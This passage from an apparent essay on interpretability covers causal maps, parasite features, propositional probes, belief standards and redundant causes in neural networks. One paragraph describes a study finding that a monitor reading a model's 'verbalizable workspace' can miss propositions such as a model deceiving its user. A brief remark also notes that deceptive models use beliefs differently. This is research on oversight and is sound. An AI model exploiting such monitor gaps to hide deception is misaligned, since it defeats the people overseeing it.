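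Another option is to count the map as part of the explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures the length of an explanation by adding the length of the description of the model's structure to the length of the interpretation of its parts. A map that looks up every input would be very long, so it would score poorly. But the length of the interpretation depends partly on who is interpreting, so this measure reduces the freedom to choose a map without removing it.

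Even linear maps can find variables that the network does not use. In Adder 2, *L*₃ holds *a*, *L*₁ holds *b* + *c*, and the idle unit *L*₂ holds *b*. A linear map can define the subtotal *S* as *L*₃ + *L*₂ and the third number as *L*₁ − *L*₂. For the inputs 1, 3, 5, these are 4 and 5, as the algorithm requires. To raise *S* to 9 while keeping *L*₂ and the third number fixed, the researcher changes *L*₃ from 1 to 6. The output becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which matches the algorithm's 9 + 5. The outputs match for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis that failed when the researcher swapped one unit now has an accuracy of 100%, although Adder 2 never adds *a* and *b*. This happens because the map gets *b* from *L*₂, which has no effect on the output, but changes *S* through *L*₃, which does.

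*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in real language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates inputs with another that changes the output, although the model's computation does not connect them. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can join two such directions whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

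To demonstrate it, they chose the rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, which no competent model of English should follow. In Pythia 1B, they learned a map under which swapping the subject's gender made the model favour "are" over "is". The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it added a linear transformation of two dimensions.

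The same kind of map appeared to find the missing carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping the supposed carry between sums often changed the answer as predicted. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry, the model still answered 98.8% of sums correctly, compared with 99.1% before. They acknowledge that other components may have compensated, so the result is strong evidence against the feature but not proof.

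There was also a geometric warning sign in both parasitic cases, where the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. The same analysis of ordinary subject-verb agreement showed that singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. This check is useful because it compares what the feature does in a swap with what it does when nobody intervenes.

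### Testing the account on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it is much of a problem. If a map lets someone completely control a network in the algorithm's terms, they are willing to say the network implements the algorithm, however strange the map is. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs.

They describe a child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she does so by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, that algorithm did not describe her ability. They argue that a map is more likely to stay accurate on new inputs if it picks out states the system relies on.

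In a test of this kind, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy on the new names was low. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a variable that the model uses for any name. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite positive evidence for simpler maps. In that work, variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

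But generalisation does not rule out every false variable. The linear map for Adder 2 is correct for all numbers, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested their parasite features on held-out examples. To show that a variable is operative, a researcher therefore also needs evidence from the network's normal computation, such as the result of deleting the variable or of the geometric check.

An account's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it explains a single answer. An account that is right in 80% of swaps might be right every time on one kind of prompt and nearly useless on another. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the results of swaps between pairs of inputs to separate the inputs on which an account works from those on which it fails. Someone who wants to explain one answer can then check which group the prompt belongs to.

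Which variables count as operative still depends on the maps that the researcher allows. If only single units count, Adder 2 computes its answer from *a* and *b* + *c*. If any linear map counts, it also computes the answer from *a* + *b* and *c*. The same difficulty arises with real networks, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many algorithms can match a single network. Under the fourth position, researchers can therefore determine whether a variable caused an output only after someone has justified a choice of maps.

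## Whether one activation pattern can be one belief

To claim that a belief was causally active, one must say which state of the network that belief is. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point. Several critics of the 1990 argument, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, proposed that the point for "Dogs have fur" is the network's belief that dogs have fur.

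### Patterns and verdicts

The pattern cannot be the whole belief, because Network A also has a pattern for "Dogs have scales", which it classifies as false. Reversing the signs of the output unit's bias and its four incoming weights would change every output *y* to 1 − *y*. The network would then classify "Dogs have fur" as false, although its hidden units would still take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). The pattern represents the sentence, and later weights determine whether the network classifies it as true.

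Ramsey and colleagues object on other grounds. Activation patterns are brief, while beliefs such as the one about kangaroos last for years. People also hold many beliefs at once, but a network has at most one activation pattern at a time.

The objection about number has less force against larger networks, where one pattern can be the sum of many features. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that has 34 million features, about 100 of which are active at a time. A transformer also computes a separate pattern for each token at each layer, and the patterns for later tokens can depend on those for earlier ones. The model still has one overall state at a time, but that state can contain many representations.

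The objection about duration is stronger. The activations that a user's remark produces can stay available for the rest of the conversation, but no longer. Any knowledge about kangaroos that lasts between conversations must be stored in the model's weights.

### Dispositions that last

The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested identifying beliefs with dispositions, which last longer than activation patterns. A sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. In the same way, Network A is disposed to produce the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) in response to "Dogs have fur" even while it processes a sentence about fish. This disposition would be the lasting belief, and the pattern would be the belief in use.

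Ramsey and colleagues agree that such dispositions last but deny that they are discrete. While a network reacts to one sentence, it also has dispositions to react to many others, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way to make sense of the claim that one of these contributed to its response and another did not. They think an account based on dispositions cannot capture which of his two beliefs led Clouseau to suspect the butler, or whether he reached that conclusion some time ago and is now just reporting it.

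This seems right for Network A, where processing one sentence never produces the pattern for another. But in a larger network, one disposition can operate while the network answers a question about something else. In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's Dallas features activated Texas features, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. Suppose the belief that Dallas is in Texas is the model's disposition to activate Texas features in response to Dallas features. Then the belief was operative if this activation affected the answer. It would have been passive if the model had relied only on its direct link from Dallas to Austin.

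Clouseau's two beliefs could differ in the same way. This account does not require each disposition to have its own weights. People use many of the same muscles to walk and to climb stairs, but can do one without the other.

Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, also questions whether lasting beliefs and beliefs in use must be the same kind of state. The rival theory, on which thoughts are sentences in an inner code, does not treat them alike either. Its defenders cannot posit an inner sentence for everything a person believes, so they treat many lasting beliefs as dispositions. Egan adds that they have not explained how these beliefs enter into reasoning. If she is right, Ramsey and colleagues hold networks to a standard that the main alternative also fails.

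### What else Henry forgets

The 1990 argument assumes that Henry can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else. Egan doubts that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. In her example, when Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Common sense counts these as separate beliefs, so Henry loses several at once. With this qualification, Egan still accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity.

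The qualification causes trouble for Clark's counterfactual test. Suppose that before his nap Henry asked a colleague to write instead of calling. If he had not believed that he had unplugged something, he could not have believed that he had unplugged the phone, and so he would not have made the request. The test therefore counts the vaguer belief as a cause, although that belief seems to have added nothing to the effect of the more specific one.

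There may also be infinitely many beliefs to test. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. One of his suggestions is to list only the beliefs that are active at a given time. This suits causal attribution, since a belief with no active counterpart is unlikely to have produced an answer.

### Comparing one network with another

If beliefs depend on one another, a state's content may also come from its relations to other states. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a view of this kind, called state-space semantics. It treats a concept as a position in activation space, and its content depends on where it lies relative to other concepts. For example, a network's concept of a dog might lie close to its concepts of wolves and cats and far from its concept of teapots.

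Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this does not explain when two people have the same concept. The positions of two people's concepts are comparable only if their spaces have the same dimensions, which requires the dimensions to have the same meanings. But the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

Churchland replied with the help of a method from Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell that doesn't require matching dimensions. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs and measures the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two networks' patterns for input *i*, their similarity is the correlation

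$$r=\mathrm{corr}\big(\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert,\ \lVert b_i-b_j\rVert\big)$$

over all pairs of inputs. Here is an example with three invented networks:

| | Network P | Network Q | Network R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for "dog" | 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Pattern for "cat" | 3, 0 | 1, 7, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Pattern for "fish" | 0, 4 | 9, 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Distance from dog to cat | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Distance from dog to fish | 4 | 8 | 4 |
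| Distance from cat to fish | 5 | 10 | 3 |

P and Q have different numbers of units, but their distances correlate perfectly, so they arrange the three animals in the same way. P and R have the same number of units, but their distances have a correlation of −1.

The method answers the objection about dimensions, but distances alone do not always determine content. In the earlier example of superposition, the directions for rain, snow and the weekend were all 120 degrees apart, so swapping rain and snow would leave every distance unchanged. Something else has to determine which direction means rain, such as the inputs that activate it or its effects on the output.

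Fodor and Lepore also raised the problem of collateral information. A vet and a postal worker have learned different things about dogs, so their patterns for "dog" probably lie at different distances from their patterns for other concepts. It is unclear whether they have different concepts of a dog or the same concept and different beliefs. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Churchland's supporters cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to answer this. High similarity between networks trained on the same task is weak evidence about individuals who have learned different things.

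The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature on comparing neural systems as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and says it is unsettled what makes two systems alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues found that comparing distances, as Laakso and Cottrell did, can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanisms.

Suppose two networks receive photographs in which every animal is outdoors and every tool is indoors. One network could encode whether the photograph shows an animal, and the other whether it was taken outdoors. The distances between activation patterns would match perfectly across the two networks, even though the networks share no feature. A photograph of a hammer on a lawn would distinguish them, because only the second network would group it with the animals.

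Similar distances are therefore weak evidence that separately trained models share particular features. Comparing their feature dictionaries is also complicated, because two dictionaries trained on the same model can differ. These problems mainly affect generalisations across models, since a trained model's dimensions stay the same from prompt to prompt.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

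Chalmers divides beliefs and similar states into occurrent ones, which are active at a given time, and dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. For example, a person has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, whereas actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia is an occurrent state. In a neural network, he places occurrent states in the activations and dispositional states in the weights.

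He argues that interpretability should aim to identify whole propositions and a system's attitudes to them. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active might represent either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that represents a war starting might believe that one has started or aim to start one.

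His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A more ambitious version would link each attitude to earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. We could answer the question about Clouseau directly from such a log.

Current methods supply parts of such a log. Sparse autoencoders can list active features without anyone choosing them beforehand, but most of those features seem to be concepts. Chalmers thinks a few may correspond to propositions, but he calls it "out of the question" that every proposition has its own feature. Probes can test for a specific proposition. In one study he describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the representation of one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited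 the altered board. But the probes had to be trained separately for each proposition, and the training required knowing when that proposition was true.

### Reading who lives where

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to read propositions by first finding their parts. Their test passages describe two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. One passage might begin "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy." Four probes detect the names, countries, occupations and foods. The harder step is finding out which country the model has assigned to which person.

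Their method builds on earlier evidence that the activation for each name or attribute has two parts:

$$Z_{E_k}=f_E(E_k)+b_E(k),\qquad Z_{A_k}=f_A(A_k)+b_A(k).$$

Here *E*ₖ is person *k* and *A*ₖ is that person's attribute. The part *f* encodes the word, such as "Greg" or "Peru". The part *b* works like a label that connects the two. To find the directions that carry these labels, they used a 13-billion-parameter model and proceeded as follows:

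1. They moved the two people's labels to the midpoint between them, so the model could only guess who lived where and gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5.
2. They changed the name activations along one direction and the country activations along another.
3. They measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, which should happen only if the two directions match.

The researchers computed a matrix of second derivatives that describes the effect of all pairs of directions, rather than testing each pair separately. They kept the matrix's 50 strongest dimensions out of 5,120. The propositional probe then pairs each country, occupation or food with the name whose activation matches it best within those dimensions.

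Next, they tested whether the model uses these dimensions. In passages about three people, they swapped this part of the activations between two of the names. The model should then swap those two people's countries in its answers but still answer correctly about the third. Swapping 50 dimensions was enough to produce this result, while swapping random dimensions was not. They could change two people's countries without changing the third's, even though all three people share the same 50 dimensions. This comes close to the standard that Ramsey and colleagues set for a hidden code, although it concerns information in the prompt rather than beliefs stored in the weights.

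Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the probes' results with the answers the model gave when asked directly, and repeated the tests with "Always answer the opposite." inserted before each passage. The table shows the number of correct propositions recovered, divided by the number of distinct propositions in the true and recovered lists combined.

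| Passages | Asking the model | Probe | Asking, with the instruction | Probe, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

When 50 random dimensions replaced the binding dimensions, the score on template sentences fell to 0.33, about the score expected from getting half the pairings right by chance. The probe recovered complete passages less reliably, getting all six propositions right for 97% of template passages but only 55% of stories and 26% of Spanish translations.

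The instruction changed the model's answers but hardly affected the probe's output, so the model still seems to have represented who lived where. That representation may still have helped cause the answers, because a model may need to work out the right answer before it can give the opposite one.

### How much of a proposition the probe finds

Feng and colleagues infer the relation between a person and an attribute from the attribute's category, not from the probe, so a country always yields "lives in" and an occupation always yields "works as". If a passage said that Carol had left Italy, the result would presumably still be that she lives there. The probe also cannot distinguish a proposition the model accepts from one it merely supposes. In Chalmers's terms, the probe detects connected concepts, but not the full proposition or the attitude to it.

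The label may not be specific to any proposition. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the dimensions that determine binding mainly encode order, and Feng and colleagues found that their dimensions partly capture the relative order of the words. The model may therefore connect Greg with Peru because they are the first person and the first country mentioned. If Laura came first, Greg and Peru would have the second label, although the proposition would be the same. According to *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), the position of the dimensions that carry this information also varies between contexts, though in a consistent way.

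If so, no single activation pattern is the model's belief that Greg lives in Peru, because the patterns differ between passages and other propositions reuse the same label. The belief depends on a match between the patterns at two places in the text. This counts against the proposal about (21, 75, 73, 12), but not against causal attribution, because an experimenter can still change the match and see whether the answer changes.

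A sentence about a model tricking its user contains the same concepts as one about a user tricking the model, but only the first describes a deceptive model, so matching words alone cannot distinguish them. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether one proposed monitoring method could tell such sentences apart. The method reads the verbalizable workspace, a small part of the residual stream whose contents translate easily into words.

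In three language models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, probes on the full residual stream identified who did what to whom almost perfectly. Probes on the workspace did worse than probes on a random part of the same size. Removing the workspace's most active directions specifically damaged the assignment of roles in only one of the three models. A log based on the workspace could therefore contain the right concepts but omit a proposition that the model represents elsewhere.

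### Four standards for belief

A different approach starts with the marks of belief in general. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal mark that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the mark is mostly right about things the model should know.
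- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rephrasings of the same claim.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in a way appropriate to belief, when producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single requirement is enough for an activation pattern to count as a belief. Some early probes were over 80% accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their training data contained no negations. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth in the original data.

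Coherence has the same weakness, because properties other than truth can also be consistent, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. The direction that separated true from false sentences about cities differed between positive and negated sentences, which is some evidence against uniformity.

Use is the hardest requirement to test. If an experimenter changes a noun's representation from plural to singular, the model should predict a singular verb. The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it also depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them differently.

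The evidence has since improved. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards to several models. Large models separated true from false sentences well, and pushing activations along the directions found by the probes reliably changed later behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Results were particularly good for individual attention heads.

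Even if a model met all four standards perfectly, that would not show which of its beliefs produced an answer, because all its beliefs share the same truth direction. To test whether the model believes that umbrellas keep people dry, a researcher gives it that sentence and measures its activation along the truth direction. This measures how the model would react if it received the sentence, which is a disposition like the one Block and Jackson proposed.

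Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of the claim about umbrellas towards falsehood, the model might choose the newspaper. But the prompt doesn't contain that claim, so the experimenter would first have to find out where, if anywhere, the model represents it while choosing. The truth direction doesn't provide this information.

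*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a behavioural standard. If a model acts as though it has a belief, a single number for the state of that belief should be enough to predict its answers to various questions fairly well. Meeting this standard could help establish that the model has the belief, but would not show that the belief caused any particular answer.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

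Researchers can also try to change a stored belief directly. Chalmers describes an experiment on the language model GPT-J, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for the tower's name, then used denoising to find which original activations restored the answer. Those in a middle layer mattered most, apart from the activations just before the output. They then altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome".

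The edit affected some related answers too. For example, when asked how to visit the Eiffel Tower, the altered model recommended flying to Rome. This is some evidence that the edit changed more than one memorized sentence. But the altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". Changes also seemed to depend on particular words, with "Cheese" and "Fromage" handled quite separately.

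One explanation is that the edit changed only part of the model's belief. Another is that the model never had a single belief about the tower's location, but separate links from the tower to the city and from the city to the tower. In that case, the answers to the two kinds of prompt would have different causes, even though an English speaker would attribute both to "the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Anyone asking whether that belief caused an answer would need to specify which link they meant.

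Egan's point about Henry also makes it hard to say what a perfect edit would do. She reports that Forster and Saidel built a simple network in which someone can add or delete a single distributed representation, so shared storage does not rule out precise edits. But a model that believed the tower was in Rome should also believe that it is in Italy, and should stop recommending it to visitors in Paris. It is less clear what the model should believe about the tower's history, because someone who thinks the tower has moved to Rome would still believe that it was built in Paris, while someone who thinks it has always been in Rome would not. Researchers therefore have to decide which other answers should change before they can judge whether they have altered only one belief.

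## What removal tests miss when causes are redundant

Even if an experimenter could remove exactly one belief, they might not learn whether that belief had caused an action. Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Stich replies with the case of Inspector Clouseau, who concludes that the butler is lying. Clouseau could have based this conclusion on his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel or both. Suppose he used only the train belief. If he had lacked it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The train belief would then have caused his conclusion, even though he would have reached it without that belief.

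Stich thinks such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that would each lead to the same conclusion. He calls them all over-determined, but it helps to separate two situations. In overdetermination, two or more active causes are each enough to produce the effect, as when Clouseau reasons from both beliefs. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent, as when Clouseau reasons only from the train belief.

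### Two networks with the same answers

Let *t* be 1 if the train belief is active and *h* be 1 if the hotel belief is active. An output *y* of 1 means "the butler is lying". A network called Either computes

$$y=\max(t,\,h),$$

and a network called Backup computes

$$b=h\,(1-t),\qquad y=\max(t,\,b).$$

In Backup, the hotel belief can affect the output only through the unit *b*, and the train belief keeps *b* at 0. In this case, *t* and *h* are both 1.

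| Test | Output of Either | Output of Backup |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 |
| Remove *t* | 1 | 1 |
| Remove *h* | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove *t*, hold the other units at their actual values | 1 | 0 |
| Remove *h*, hold the other units at their actual values | 1 | 1 |

Removing one belief at a time finds no cause in either network. Removing both shows that they matter together, but not whether Clouseau used one or both. More tests of this kind would not help, because the two networks give the same output for every combination of *t* and *h*.

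They differ only internally. When an experimenter removes *t* from Backup, *b* rises from 0 to 1 and compensates for the loss. A frozen-path test prevents this by holding *b* at 0, and the output then falls to 0. Removing *h* under the same conditions does not change the output. So in Backup, the train belief was operative and the hotel belief was passive.

Path patching revealed the effect of rain in the coat network in the same way, by leaving the second hidden unit at 0.

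Mueller recommends adding denoising, which here means switching on one belief in a run where both are off. This finds both causes in Either. But it gives the same result in Backup, where *h* can activate *b* once *t* is off, so denoising would count the hotel belief as a cause even when Clouseau didn't use it.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* discusses a legal example with the same structure as Backup. Two fires are advancing on a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Many juries would call fire A the cause, although fire B would have destroyed the house anyway. Halpern and Pearl therefore require only that an effect depend on its cause under some contingency. For example, if firefighters had arrived after fire A but before fire B, the house's fate would have depended on fire A. It is hard to decide which contingencies to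 allow, because the house's fate would also have depended on fire B if nobody had started fire A, and that shouldn't make fire B the cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies the definition by allowing only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. Variables *X* with values *x* are an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

1. *X* = *x* and φ both actually happened.
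2. There are other variables *W*, with actual values *w*, and an alternative setting *x*′ such that φ would not have happened if *X* had been *x*′ while *W* stayed at *w*:

$$[X\leftarrow x',\;W\leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi .$$

3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

When *W* is empty, the second condition is the ordinary counterfactual test. Halpern illustrates a nonempty *W* with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

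In Backup, *t* = 1 is a cause for the same reason, with *b* held fixed. The hotel belief is not a cause, because *t* keeps the output at 1 whatever the value of *h*. In Either, neither belief is a cause alone, because the other keeps the output at 1. The two beliefs together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition.

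The original definition, from 2001, lets contingencies change the other variables too. It counts each belief in Either as a cause by itself, because the output depends on *t* when *h* is 0, and on *h* when *t* is 0. Without a further condition, it would also count the hotel belief in Backup. That condition requires the outcome to still occur under the contingency when any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. With *t* at 0 and *h* at 1, returning *b* to 0 makes the output 0, so the hotel belief is not a cause.

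Both versions can distinguish Stich's three possibilities, but they lose part of the appeal of Clark's proposal, which didn't require anyone to find a separate state for each belief. To tell Backup from Either, someone has to find *b* and recognise that it carries the influence of the hotel belief. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that *b* is the sort of discrete state they think distributed networks lack.

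Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model includes. If we leave *b* out of Backup, the equation becomes *y* = max(*t*, *h*), and the hotel belief becomes part of the cause. Halpern and Pearl welcome this dependence because it lets people argue about which model describes the situation better. In a neural network, the equations are known, but researchers still have to choose whether the variables are layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features. A researcher who treated a component containing both *t* and *b* as a single variable could not run the frozen-path test.

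### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an early example of a backup in a language model. They were studying how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John, in which it prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that works mainly in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
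2. Inhibition heads use this information to direct later attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three they knew about. They were surprised that the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had compensated. Four of the eight had behaved much like name movers even before the removal.

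They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which could teach it to work with parts missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout isn't necessary for it.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer's output is replaced and later layers can respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute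 more. At middle layers, such later changes restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in this compensation across prompts.

### Compensation without a backup

A network can compensate for a removed component without having a backup, if a later component had been counteracting the removed one. McGrath and colleagues found that late perceptron layers often lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less when an earlier layer stops promoting that answer. Suppose one component adds 1 to an answer's score, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too.

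Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this anti-erasure. They also found compensation in the model's final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so *S* falls to a smaller number *S*′ and the normalisation enlarges everything that remains. If the answer's original logit is *L*, and removing the head takes away its direct effect *D*, the logit changes by

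$$\Delta=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)L-\frac{S}{S'}\,D .$$

For example, with *L* = 10, *D* = 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ = 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The removal test therefore understates the head's contribution by more than a third, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat it as a rough guide.

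Earlier work had studied compensation on narrow tasks or after removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models as they processed ordinary text, including a million tokens in Pythia-1B. They found compensation for many heads in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the original effect on another. The neurons responsible also varied. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. An average rate of compensation is therefore of little use for correcting a removal test on a single answer.

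### How much the backups were already doing

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, applied a frozen-path test to the backup name movers. On their prompts, GPT-2 Small scored the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. Removing the three name movers lowered this gap to 2.29. Also holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run lowered it by another 0.57. The measured effect of the name movers tripled, from 0.28 to 0.85.

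This resembles the Backup network, except that the real backups already contributed to the answer before the removal. Their direct contribution was 0.57 logits before it and 1.68 afterwards, so a test after the removal would greatly overstate their role in the original answer. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and noted that the effects of several components usually add up. When they do, removing any one component makes some visible difference.

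Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is misleading to describe backups as switching on. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of values instead of simply removing them. On their scale, λ = 1 is the neurons' actual value, λ = −1 is their value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is the midpoint. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later component *r* roughly followed a straight line:

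$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, so these components contributed more to the right verdict as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at other values, depending on the model. A component that stayed inactive until the signal was lost would have produced a bend instead of a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that removal releases an opposition that was present all along. They chose components whose outputs were connected with words for truth and falsity, so these counts do not show how common compensation is elsewhere in the models.

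A straight line is evidence against a sudden switch, but not against a backup. In the Backup network, *b* equals 1 − *t* when *h* is 1, which is also a straight line with a negative slope. A more informative test is to measure what a component contributes once the original signal is gone. A component that only subtracts part of the signal would then contribute nothing, whereas a backup would support the answer. The backup name movers supported the right name more strongly after the removal, so at least some of their compensation was more than reduced opposition to that name. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task and found negative slopes for seven, which either kind of component could produce.

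Opposition between components seems to be widespread. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output in five of seven model families. The average similarity in direction between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer could push in the direction of the missing output, especially early in the network. Removal tests are therefore likely to underestimate the effects of some layers even where no backup exists. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup name movers.

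### The hiker and the boulder

Redundancy also breaks a rule that people often use to reason about chains of causes: if C depends on B and B depends on A, then C depends on A. Ned Hall's hiker shows how it fails. Let *A* be 1 if a boulder rolls towards the hiker, *B* be 1 if the hiker ducks, and *C* be 1 if the hiker survives:

$$B=A,\qquad C=\max(1-A,\;B).$$

When the boulder rolls, all three are 1. Setting *B* to 0 then makes *C* 0, but setting *A* to 0 leaves *C* at 1.

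Mueller gives two sets of conditions from Halpern under which the rule does hold. In the first set, one value of *A* must produce a value of *B* that produces the actual outcome. A second value of *A* must produce a different value of *B*, and these two new values together must produce a different outcome. The hiker's case fails the last condition, because a hiker who doesn't duck when there is no boulder still survives. The second set requires that *A* can make *B* take any of its possible values, and that every path from *A* to the outcome *C* passes through *B*. The hiker's case fails this set because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly.

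Mueller expects both sets of conditions to fail in most neural networks, partly because each added layer multiplies the number of routes. In a simple network with 1,000 units per layer, a million routes connect two units that have two layers between them. Treating the entire residual stream as one variable would combine all the routes but would not show which feature mattered.

The coat network also breaks the rule. On a day with rain and snow, the decision to take a coat depends on the first hidden unit, which depends on rain, but the decision does not depend on rain. Under Halpern's definition, rain still counts as a cause, because the decision does depend on it when the second hidden unit is held at 0. The boulder does not count as a cause of the hiker's survival, because a crouching hiker survives whether or not the boulder falls. A removal test gives the same negative result for both,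 although only the rain helped produce the outcome.

In an attribution graph, a feature may promote an answer by one route and oppose it equally by another, so finding one strong chain of edges is not enough to show that the answer depended on the feature. Researchers have to add up the effects along all the routes.

### The number feature in Pythia 70M

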